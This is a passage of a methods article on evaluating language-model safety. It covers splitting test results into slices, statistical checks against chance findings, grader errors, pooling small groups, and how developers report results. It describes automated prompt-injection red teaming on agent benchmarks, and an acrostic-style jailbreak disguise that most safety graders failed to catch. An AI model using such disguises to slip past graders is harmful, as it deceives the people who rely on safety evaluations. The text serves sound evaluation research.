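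No person checked whether the attacks used fewer strategies, but automatic labels sorted the successful training attacks into seven broad families. By the end of one run, 79% of these attacks belonged to a single family, while in another run the largest family had only 32%. Embedding distance fell by almost the same amount in both runs, so the tester could not have used it to tell which attacker had come to rely on one strategy.

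Loss of variety matters because developers often train models on the attacks that red teaming finds. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which a model was trained on attacks clustered around two templates. After the training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### What success rates can and cannot estimate

Red teaming can find failures that no input in a fixed test triggers. With Qwen3.6-35B as the target, the standard fixed attack on AgentDojo broke 10.4% of the scenarios, while Climbing the Hill broke 84.1%. A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have missed most of the scenarios where the agent was vulnerable. The gap was much smaller for Claude Haiku 5.5, where the fixed attack broke 4.1% of a sample of 97 scenarios and no attacker broke more than 6.2%.

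But 84.1% is not an estimate of how often the agent would fail in use, because red teamers choose inputs they expect to cause failures and usually try many times. The most thorough version of AutoPI makes up to 529 attempts per scenario and counts the scenario as broken if any attempt works. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 529 attempts per scenario would break 99.5% of scenarios. AutoPI also has access to the user's task, which a real attacker would seldom know. Damianakis and Psounis state that their rates are neither estimates of real-world risk nor a limit on what other attackers could achieve.

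The rates are more useful for comparing models, if each model faces the same attacker with the same number of attempts. Even then, a model may look safer only because the attacker's methods are better suited to the other models. To estimate how often failures occur in use, a tester needs a random sample of real inputs.

Red teamers also focus on different subjects from the ones that cause users trouble. Weidinger and colleagues' clusters included a fourth dataset of real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell in a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of the conversations from the three red-teaming projects. Another 13% concerned image analysis and software, which the red teamers rarely tested. Some of the difference may come from writing style or from the tools available. STAR's testers, for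 example, could not upload files.

Flagged conversations also leave out some real failures. Someone who asks for help with a crime and gets it is unlikely to complain, and someone who receives subtly dangerous medical advice may never notice. Red teamers can deliberately look for both kinds of failure.

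## Checking that a slice is a real failure pattern

Every method so far can find a slice whose unsafe rate is high only by chance. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 5% of prompts on every subject, and a tester divides 2,000 prompts into 40 slices of 50. Each slice should produce two or three unsafe responses, but there is about a 79% chance that at least one will produce six or more, a rate of 12%. A tester who looks for the worst slice will therefore usually find one that seems to need attention. On new prompts, its rate would probably fall back towards 5%.

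*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that researchers who search a clinical trial for patients harmed by the treatment choose a subgroup because its estimated effect is extreme, so the estimate tends to exaggerate the harm. Medical statisticians call this the winner's curse. The usual confidence interval also contains the true effect less often than it should, because it is calculated as if the researchers had chosen the subgroup before the trial.

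### Separate data for finding and testing

Testers should check a slice on different examples from the ones that suggested it. They first write down the candidate slices, defining each precisely enough for someone else to apply. Candidates can come from a taxonomy, a slice discovery method or a person reading errors.

The tester then splits the remaining examples at random into a discovery set and a holdout set. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) kept all responses to a prompt in the same set, because with near-copies in both sets, a coincidental pattern in one would also appear in the other and seem confirmed. Translations and rewrites of the same request should stay together for the same reason.

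The tester computes the lift of every candidate slice on the discovery set and selects those that pass a statistical test. The tester then checks only these on the holdout set, where each must reach a minimum lift chosen in advance. A tester who changes a slice's definition after seeing the holdout results needs new data to test the new definition.

The last step is to collect or write new examples that match the slice's description. The discovery and holdout sets come from the same collection and share its quirks, so a slice can look like a real failure pattern in both just because of how someone wrote those prompts.

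### Permutation tests and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction

A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce a given lift. The tester shuffles the slice labels across the examples many times, keeping the slice the same size, and records the lift each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a lift at least as large as the real one, in either direction. In the example above, a slice with six unsafe responses has a p-value of about 0.036 if the whole set has 100. That is below the usual limit of 0.05, but testing 40 slices would produce about one or two such results by chance.

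The Benjamini–Hochberg correction makes the limit depend on the number of candidates, *L*. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *r* that satisfies the following condition, and selects every slice up to that rank:

p-value at rank *r* ≤ *q* × *r* ÷ *L*

Here *q* is the target for the false discovery rate, which is the share of selected slices that are false alarms, averaged over many repetitions of the audit. With 40 candidates and *q* at 10%, if only one slice stands out, it needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. That takes nine unsafe responses out of 50 instead of six. The limit is looser when many slices stand out, so the tenth-ranked slice needs a p-value of only 0.025 or less.

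A stricter method uses the same shuffles of the failures for every slice and compares each slice's real lift with the largest lift across all slices in each shuffle. This limits the chance of reporting even one false slice when none is real.

Pope and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to check descriptions of how two versions of a model differ. One language model read roughly 20 pairs of responses and proposed a difference. Another then scored how well responses to held-out prompts fitted the description, without labels showing which version wrote them. For a Llama model retrained on another model's reasoning, an average of 108 of 135 proposals were statistically significant after the correction. For a model with edited factual knowledge, only 41 of 135 were.

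A difference can pass the test without being large. In the second case, the descriptions that passed separated the two versions' responses with an average score of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### JANUS

JANUS, a procedure from Repantis and colleagues, combines a discovery test with a holdout check. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question needs a long chain of lookups. It then makes decoys by picking real properties and shuffling their labels across the discovery examples. Each decoy applies to as many examples as the original property, but any connection with the failures is due to chance.

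For any proposed limit on the size of the lift, JANUS counts how many real properties and how many decoys exceed it. With *L* real properties and *K* decoys, it estimates the share of false alarms as:

estimated false share = (*L* ÷ *K*) × decoys that pass ÷ real properties that pass

It uses the lowest limit that keeps the estimated share of passing properties that passed by luck at or below 10%. For example, if six of ten real properties and 12 of 200 decoys pass, the decoy pass rate is 6%. At that rate, we would expect about 0.6 of the ten real properties to pass by luck. That is 10% of the six that passed, so the limit is acceptable. A selected property must then show a lift of at least 10 points in the same direction on the holdout set, with enough examples inside and outside the slice.

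In the controlled audit of 160 questions about linked tables, Repantis and colleagues put 80 questions in each set. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties:

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 points | +42 points |
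| Long chain, indirect question, confusing extra rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 points | +34 points |
| Long chain, confusing extra rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 points | +42 points |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 points | +30 points |
| Needed rows near the ends of tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 points | −30 points |

The three largest lifts all shrank on the holdout set, as expected from the winner's curse. The first five properties also probably describe a single problem. Long chains with flattened tables had a lower error rate than long chains in general, and so did long chains with confusing extra rows. Both slices passed only because they contain long chains. To find out whether an extra property matters, a tester should compare the narrower slice with the rest of the broader one.

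JANUS confirmed no failure patterns in samples from two public benchmarks: 150 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 115 from LongBench v2, which asks about long documents. None of the seven properties tested on MuSiQue or the 41 tested on LongBench v2 passed even the discovery stage. On the same results, SliceLine had returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% for MuSiQue and 85% to 93% for LongBench v2, compared with overall rates of 44% and 51%.

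A separate analysis of LongBench v2 suggests how such groups arise. Of 34 properties, 20 had a discovery lift of at least 10 points, and one of these exceeded a limit set by the decoys. Questions with a high density of names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the others, but the gap was 5 points on the holdout set. SliceLine's 93% group was defined partly by the absence of this property. The property's p-value was 0.008 on its own and 0.28 after the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which would therefore also have rejected it.

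### False reports and missed patterns

To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the failures so that no real pattern remained, then repeated the audit 50,000 times. With the LongBench v2 properties, JANUS falsely confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check. The gap was smaller in the other two audits, at 3.3% versus 1.4% and 2.6% versus 1.6%.

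JANUS does worse on LongBench v2 because it used only 100 decoys for 41 properties. When no property is truly linked to failure, the properties and decoys are in effect 141 random labels, and one of the 41 properties has the largest lift up to 29% of the time. No decoy then exceeds it, so the estimated share of false confirmations is zero. With 1,000 decoys, the share of runs with a false confirmation fell from 8.4% to 3.7%. Benjamini–Hochberg, the standard method, selected the same six properties as JANUS in the controlled audit at a 10% target, so a tester loses little by using it.

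Missed patterns are a bigger problem in audits of this size. In the simulations from the first section, JANUS had an 80% chance of detecting a real pattern only when the difference reached about 36 to 37 points for the two larger audits and 46 to 47 points for LongBench v2. Its failure to confirm any patterns on the public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the errors there have none.

More data would help only up to a point, because the difference on the holdout set must be at least 10 points. A true difference of exactly 10 points would pass about half the time at any sample size, and smaller differences would pass less often as the sample grew. The minimum should therefore be well below the smallest difference that matters to the developer.

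Checking also uses prompts that could have gone into the search. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that between 40% and 95% of the patterns language models reported when searching another model's behaviour were false. Reserving half of the queries for a test on new inputs lowered the share of false patterns to around the 10% target, but the searches then found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

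The test used e-values. An e-value is like the money held by a bettor who starts with $1 and bets against the assumption that there is no pattern. If the assumption is true, the money does not grow on average. E-values from separate batches multiply, so two batches with e-values of 5 give 25. With ten candidates and a 10% target, a pattern needs an e-value of 100 if it is the only one that stands out. The guarantee holds however much the candidates overlap, and the tester can decide after each batch whether to continue. Madras and colleagues developed a version called DISCO that corrects for the number of candidates actually tested instead of a maximum set in advance. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

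### How many prompts a slice needs

For a slice of *n* prompts with an unsafe rate of *p*, the 95% interval extends about this far either way:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If 20% of the responses to a slice of 41 prompts are unsafe, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. DiagSafe's finest labels each cover about this many prompts. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many prompts. When none of the responses are unsafe, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero, since the true rate for a slice of 41 could still be up to about 7%.

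Comparing two slices takes far more prompts. To tell an unsafe rate of 5% from one of 10% with 80% power, a tester needs about 435 prompts in each slice. Even DiagSafe's broad categories average only 317 prompts.

The figure of 435 applies to a single planned comparison. If the slice had to be the only one of 40 candidates to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the tester would need over 800 prompts per group. The tester needs fewer prompts if they use the existing data to choose one or two suspicious slices and then write several hundred new prompts for those alone.

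### Can people describe a slice correctly?

A slice discovery method usually returns a set of examples, and someone has to work out what the examples have in common before collecting more. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Some groups came from the slice discovery methods Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the model's errors. For each group, the students wrote a hypothesis about where the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

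The students produced 180 hypotheses. For each one, the researchers searched for photographs that matched the description, whether or not the model had failed on them, and found at least 15 for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the object in general. Of the hypotheses based on random errors, 35% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more planted failures than Domino in Plumb and colleagues' tests, so a method's success at finding planted failures may not predict how useful it is to people.

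Descriptions that fit their slices well were no more likely to be correct. Of the students' descriptions of slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

A good fit can mislead because it measures only how many of the slice's members match the description. If a search returns only a group's failures, as in the earlier example of zebras with people, the description can fit perfectly even if the model does no worse on the whole group than on anything else. The tester needs to know how many of all the prompts that match the description fail.

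### Retrieving everything that matches

SemSlicer, a tool that Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) present in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, finds the examples in a dataset that match a description. The user enters a phrase such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question for a language model, usually with a few labelled examples. The language model answers the question for every text in the dataset, including those the tested model handled correctly. A keyword search would miss many of the matching texts. When the researchers searched hotel reviews for the word "location", they found only 6% of the reviews about location.

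SemSlicer was tested on 26 slices with known members. In its best automatic setting, it averaged an F1 score of 71.6% and cost about $1.70 to search 6,000 comments, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators. The tested models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices, and SemSlicer identified all seven.

It also raised one false alarm. A hate-speech classifier was 70.6% accurate on comments about gay people, slightly better than its average of 69.4%, but only 63.8% accurate on the comments that SemSlicer retrieved. Errors in choosing a slice's members can therefore dilute a lift, but they can also create one if the wrongly included examples are unusually hard. Reading a sample of the retrieved examples would help catch these errors.

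A tester may also discover that the phrase doesn't describe what they are looking for. One researcher asked for texts about gender, received many that merely contained words like "she", and realised they were actually interested in power imbalances. The tester can reasonably change the phrase at this stage, but should settle on it before looking at the failure rates.

A later study of language models, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), tested whether automatic methods could describe known weaknesses. These were school maths standards and exam subjects where a model got at least a third of the questions wrong. A grader scored the closest description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Giving GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and subject area. A method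 that first clustered the embeddings never scored above 3.3. The scores do not penalise false descriptions, so they do not show how many of the proposed weaknesses were real.

Stringham and colleagues also asked 20 people to predict when GPT-3.5 would fail, before and after reading descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen of them predicted better afterward, but everyone saw the same 20 questions both times, so practice may explain some of the gain. On questions about machine learning, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit. Before relying on a description, a tester should have two people use it to sort the same prompts and check whether they agree.

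### When the grader creates the slice

A slice can pass all these checks and still not be a real failure pattern if the grader makes more mistakes inside it than outside. The same mistakes recur on the holdout set and on fresh prompts, so repeating the test makes the result look more certain without exposing them.

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much graders' errors vary. They collected 37,660 responses from four Chinese models to 538 risky prompts and 8,877 versions of those prompts disguised with 21 methods. They then compared the verdicts of seven automatic graders with reference labels. On the disguised prompts, the graders caught 23% to 64% of the unsafe responses. Six graders wrongly flagged 3% to 15% of the safe responses, while the seventh, PolyGuard, flagged 69%.

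The graders' errors depended heavily on the type of disguise. The most effective disguise hid a message in the first characters of separate pieces of text and asked the model to extract it. About 91% of the responses were unsafe, but no grader detected more than 26% of the unsafe ones. On three role-play disguises, about 10% to 13% of the responses were unsafe, and PolyGuard flagged nearly all the safe ones as unsafe. An evaluation that used PolyGuard would have reported an unsafe rate of at least 85% for the role-play slices and at most 33% for the hidden messages, reversing their true order. The errors varied less by harm topic. Apart from PolyGuard, the graders disagreed with the reference labels on 14% to 24% of the disguised prompts in every topic.

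The reference labels are uncertain. Three language models assigned most of them, and experts checked only samples, including 20% of the cases where all three agreed. The policy is also so strict that even an accurate translation of a sentence praising smoking counts as unsafe, so some of the graders' apparent misses may come from a difference in standards. This difference is unlikely to explain PolyGuard's behaviour on the role-play prompts.

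Graders also differed by topic and language in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), which had six language models grade the same responses in six languages. After a correction for chance agreement, most models gave more consistent safety verdicts across translations for violent or criminal requests than for advice in regulated fields such as finance. But the correction exaggerates inconsistency when nearly all verdicts are the same, as they often were for advice. The clearer problem is that Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other graders, judged most of the advice unsafe, so the choice of grader could determine whether financial advice appears to be a failure group.

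To check a suspicious slice, the tester can have people grade a random sample of responses inside and outside it, including ones the grader passed. If the grader misses a share *m* of the unsafe responses in a slice and wrongly flags a share *a* of the safe ones, then:

true unsafe rate = (flagged rate − *a*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *a*)

Suppose the grader flags 20% of the responses in the slice as unsafe and 8% of those outside it. It misses 20% of unsafe responses in both groups, but wrongly flags 12% of safe responses inside the slice and 3% outside. The true rates of unsafe responses are then about 11.8% and 6.5%, so grader errors account for more than half of the 12-point gap.

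The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *m* and *a*. If the 12% was estimated from 50 safe responses, the true value could be from about 3% to 21%, so the slice's unsafe rate could be anywhere from zero to about 22%. For a slice of about a hundred responses, having people grade all of them is simpler.

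## Combining axes within a test budget

Once a tester has collected and graded a set of responses, regrouping them along another axis takes only analysis time. New prompts, repeated responses and human grading use more of the test budget, so the tester has to decide which slices need them. The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that applied all five kinds of axis to one safety test and counted the failures found with each. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, so the best guidance comes from narrower comparisons.

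### Comparisons on the same data

The chest-drain finding in the first section came from an early comparison of this kind. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used three methods to find subgroups of medical images on which a model performed poorly: labelling subgroups in advance, having a radiologist review the model's errors, and clustering.

Labelling subgroups in advance exposed weaknesses in models tested on two datasets. One model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of an uncommon type. Another model, which separated normal from abnormal X-rays of limbs, scored 0.91 overall but 0.76 on degenerative joint disease.

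The chest X-rays came with labels for 14 diseases, but not for drains. The radiologist looked through the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Labelling the drains then showed that when the model reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if the patient had a drain and 60% of the time if not.

To test clustering, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the model's internal features and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Collapsed lungs without a drain made up 83% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster, 16% in the low-error cluster and 20% in the whole set. Clustering failed on the limb X-rays. Degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, so a tester would probably have missed the weakness that labelling had exposed.

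The comparison is incomplete because the radiologist reviewed errors only in the chest images. The researchers also knew which subgroups to look for when they judged the clusters. A tester without that knowledge would still have to notice the missing drains.

Later work helps explain why no single method is enough. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering can also miss failures. A network learns in training to ignore differences that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how the image was taken, so its embeddings may not separate failures that depend on them.

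*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) compared an error-aware search with two clustering methods on records of AI agents fixing software bugs. The search looked for groups of similar tasks on which the agent mostly succeeded or mostly failed. Its groups had more consistent outcomes than the clusters and were similarly or more coherent. Part of the advantage in consistency came from the search optimising it directly, which ordinary clustering does not do.

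*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) provides the closest comparison on a safety task, covering harm topic, language and the uncertainty of responses. It analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages. Responses were more uncertain in languages with little training data, but 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in those languages, so a tester who assumed that English was the safest language would have been wrong about those 22.

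Koyejo also found that models refuse different types of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. If so, a tester with a small budget may learn more from adding languages or prompt formats than from dividing topics more finely. But a shared mechanism does not rule out local gaps, such as the one DiagSafe found between copyright and trade secrets.

### What crossing costs

Crossing two axes can reveal failures that neither shows alone, as in the four-cell example, but the number of prompts in each combination, or cell, quickly becomes small. Li and colleagues split DiagSafe's prompts about equally between Chinese and English, which leaves about 21 per label in each language. About 30% of the prompts are multi-turn conversations, so a further split by length would divide each group of 21 into roughly 15 single-turn and six multi-turn prompts. Even if a model gave no unsafe responses to 21 prompts,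 its true unsafe rate could be as high as about 13%.

Crossing axes can also create misleading differences between cells. In the first section's 2,000-prompt example, the language slice had 50 prompts, and about 24 of the responses would be expected to be unsafe. Crossing language with the ten topics leaves five prompts per cell, four of them from the failure group. The failure is equally common in every topic, but there is a 79% chance that at least one cell will have four or five unsafe responses, and an 85% chance that at least one will have none or one. The tester might conclude that the failure depends on topic, even though the language slice alone describes it correctly.

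Testers can stay within budget by balancing the axes when they write the prompts, without necessarily reporting every cell. DiagSafe's 84 labels, two languages and two conversation lengths make 336 cells, so 50 prompts per cell would take 16,800 prompts. Fifty per label takes only 4,200. If the tester spreads languages and lengths evenly over the labels, those 4,200 prompts also include 2,100 for each language, 2,100 for each length and 1,050 for each combination of language and length. Balancing the axes also prevents the distortion seen in DiagSafe's topic table, where some topics had a larger share of difficult tasks than others.

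### Minimum sizes and reweighting

Rare slices need a minimum number of prompts, because a random sample will contain too few. If 1% of real requests are in a particular language, a random sample of 2,000 will include about 20. The tester can instead write 200 prompts in that language and 1,800 in the others, then weight the results by how common each slice is in use:

overall rate = sum over slices of (share of real use × unsafe rate in the slice)

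In the earlier example, a model failed on 20% of prompts in such a language and 4% of the rest. The unweighted failure rate in this test would be 5.6%, because the test over-represents the rare language. Weighting corrects it to 4.16%.

Oversampling here cuts the standard error for the rare language from 8.9 percentage points to 2.8, while raising the standard error for the weighted overall rate only from 0.45 to 0.46. But if the tester wrote 1,800 prompts in the rare language and 200 in all the others combined, the overall standard error would triple to about 1.4 points.

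The weights have to come from real usage data, which outside testers seldom have. Without it, a tester can report each slice separately or calculate the overall rate under several plausible usage mixes. Weighting by use also gives rare but severe harms little effect on the overall rate, so their slices need separate limits.

### Pooling related cells

When a cell is too small to judge alone, a tester can also use data from related cells. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 5,000 diabetes patients, including 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often leave out such small groups or merge them into an "other" category,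 where a problem could go unnoticed.

Herlihy and colleagues estimate each group's result as a baseline plus a contribution from each attribute and each combination of attributes. The method penalises large contributions, so a small group's estimate moves towards the value predicted from related groups, while a large group's stays closer to its own result. In their experiments, this was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for small groups.

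A simpler formula shows the effect. Suppose the overall unsafe rate is 10%. The rate for self-harm is 4 points below average and the rate for one language is 8 points above it, so the predicted rate for self-harm prompts in that language is 14%. The tester gives this prediction the weight of *m* extra prompts:

pooled rate = (unsafe responses + *m* × predicted rate) ÷ (prompts + *m*)

With *m* = 30, different results for the cell would lead to these estimates:

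| Prompts in the cell | Unsafe responses | Raw rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 20.4% |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 32.4% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 27.9% |

The right value of *m* depends on how accurate the predictions usually are. A value of 30 suits cells whose true rates typically differ from the prediction by about six points. In that case, pooling reduces the typical error for a 20-prompt cell from 7.6 points to 4.8.

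In the third row of the table, pooling hides nearly half of the problem if the cell really is a failure group with a 60% unsafe rate. The four-cell example is even worse, because a model that added separate effects for gender and group would predict 10% for every cell when the true rates were either 20% or zero. Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by including combinations of attributes, and they test whether the simpler model fits. That test would easily detect the problem with 500 prompts per cell, but probably not with five. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and not use a pooled estimate alone to declare a small cell safe.

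More recent studies apply pooling to language models. Koyejo's model has separate terms for a system's general robustness, the difficulty of each prompt, the difficulty of each language, and any extra weakness on a particular prompt in a particular language. Its predictions had an AUC of 0.940, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Koyejo left out all the data for one language, the AUC was still 0.875. Pooling can therefore help testers decide which untested languages to try first, but it cannot replace testing them.

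*DEPART* (2026) uses a similar approach for combinations of model, benchmark and language, many of which have only one result. It estimates how much of the variation comes from the language itself and how much from its interaction with a particular model or benchmark. The choice to pool also needs checking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory tasks. It compared how well models with and without pooling across five tasks predicted data left out of the fit, then chose a pooled model.

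### How developers slice their results

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), a safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes single-turn tests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. That makes 112 combinations, but the main table gives only one overall rate for each way of using the model. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, compared with 99.53% with the prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The unsafe rate was about 11 times as high without the prompt, so the way a company deploys a model should be a separate axis.

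The overall rate without a system prompt was 1.67 points lower than for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Anthropic attributes most of this gap to requests about illegal drugs. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, the rate for drugs must have fallen by more than 13 points. The table does not give rates by area, so readers can't check this.

Anthropic reports results on harmless requests separately, which helps show whether a model is safe only because it refuses too much. It also separates single-turn requests from longer conversations. On child safety, without a system prompt, 99.90% of single-turn responses to harmful requests were harmless, but the model behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of the multi-turn conversations. The two tests use different prompts and grading, so the gap does not measure the effect of length alone. Anthropic divides the multi-turn results by risk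 area but warns against comparing areas because each has its own grading criteria.

Policy experts also read the transcripts, as the radiologist did with the X-ray errors. They found that the model sometimes helped before establishing the user's intent, and that academic or historical framing could make it more likely to voice an extremist persona. These patterns are a reason to slice by framing, but the discussion gives no failure rate for each framing. The harmful-request results also don't give rates by language, user identity, confidence or embedding cluster. None of the seven languages is among the West African ones in which *LSR* reported steep drops in refusals.

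OpenAI also divides its published results by harm topic. Its August 2026 card for updated GPT-5.6 models lists disallowed content and mental health among its safety evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single rate cannot show whether the remaining failures share a language or a type of jailbreak.

Gray Swan, an outside tester, provides comparable results for Google's models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, has a 5.7% chance of failing under a single jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's figure for chemical weapons is 1.4%. These figures combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

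Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations into one index that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index is convenient for choosing between models, but a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little could receive similar scores. A developer would need the separate results to know what to fix.

### An order of work

A tester with a budget of 3,000 graded responses could reasonably use about 2,000 in a first run and keep 1,000 to check the results. The exact split is a matter of judgement.

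Before running the test, the tester should choose the topics, languages and groups of people to cover, and set a minimum size for slices where a failure would be especially serious. Every prompt needs labels for its topic, language, format and number of turns, and some prompts should be harmless.

After the run, the tester should look at each axis separately, then at a few pairs chosen in advance, such as language and format. The next step is to analyze the same responses further, starting with a search over the recorded labels, which is quick and produces slices that are easy to describe. The tester can then use clustering and error-aware searches to look for patterns the labels miss, and confidence scores to help choose which verdicts people should check.

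Someone should also read a random sample of the failures, including those outside the suspicious slices, and some responses the grader passed. This is slow, but it is how the radiologist found the missing drains.

The tester uses the reserve to run new prompts in the most suspicious slices. A thousand responses are enough to confirm one increase in failure rate from 5% to 10%, or about six increases from 5% to 20%, so the tester can follow up only a few candidates. The tester should choose them by the severity of the failure as well as the size of the increase. Part of the reserve should also go to red teaming.

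Testers can retest an updated model with fewer runs. Muse and colleagues run a few representative tasks from each slice on the new version, use changes in the agent's behaviour to predict which slices have got worse, and test those first. On software tasks, the only kind they tried, this found worsened slices more efficiently than testing in random order. For a first look at a new model, a tester who can run only about 50 tasks can sample by cluster, as Saban did. Both methods still need an occasional full run, because an update can create a failure in a slice that used to be safe.

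### What to report about a slice

Medical testing offers a precedent. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for test datasets to mark out relevant subsets and include the information needed to identify them. It also notes that performance on subsets is an important part of US Food and Drug Administration approval.

A safety report should give enough detail for a reader to recreate each slice and judge how strong the evidence is. An entry for the language slice in the 2,000-prompt example might look like this:

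| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Prompts written in the language by native speakers |
| Size and result | 24 unsafe responses to 50 prompts (48%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 34% to 62% |
| Comparison | 78 unsafe responses to the other 1,950 prompts (4%) |
| Slices examined | 47: ten topics, 12 languages, 20 clusters and five confidence bands |
| Follow-up | 91 unsafe responses to 200 new prompts (45.5%) |
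| Grading | People regraded all 50 original responses and changed no verdicts |
| Axes not tried | User identity, prompt format and number of turns |

The count of slices examined should include slices where the tester found nothing and any the tester tried and dropped. If the report gives a pooled or weighted rate, it should also state the method and the weights.

Readers need a list of the axes that were not tried to interpret a good result. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If a report names the missing settings, the next tester also knows where to start.
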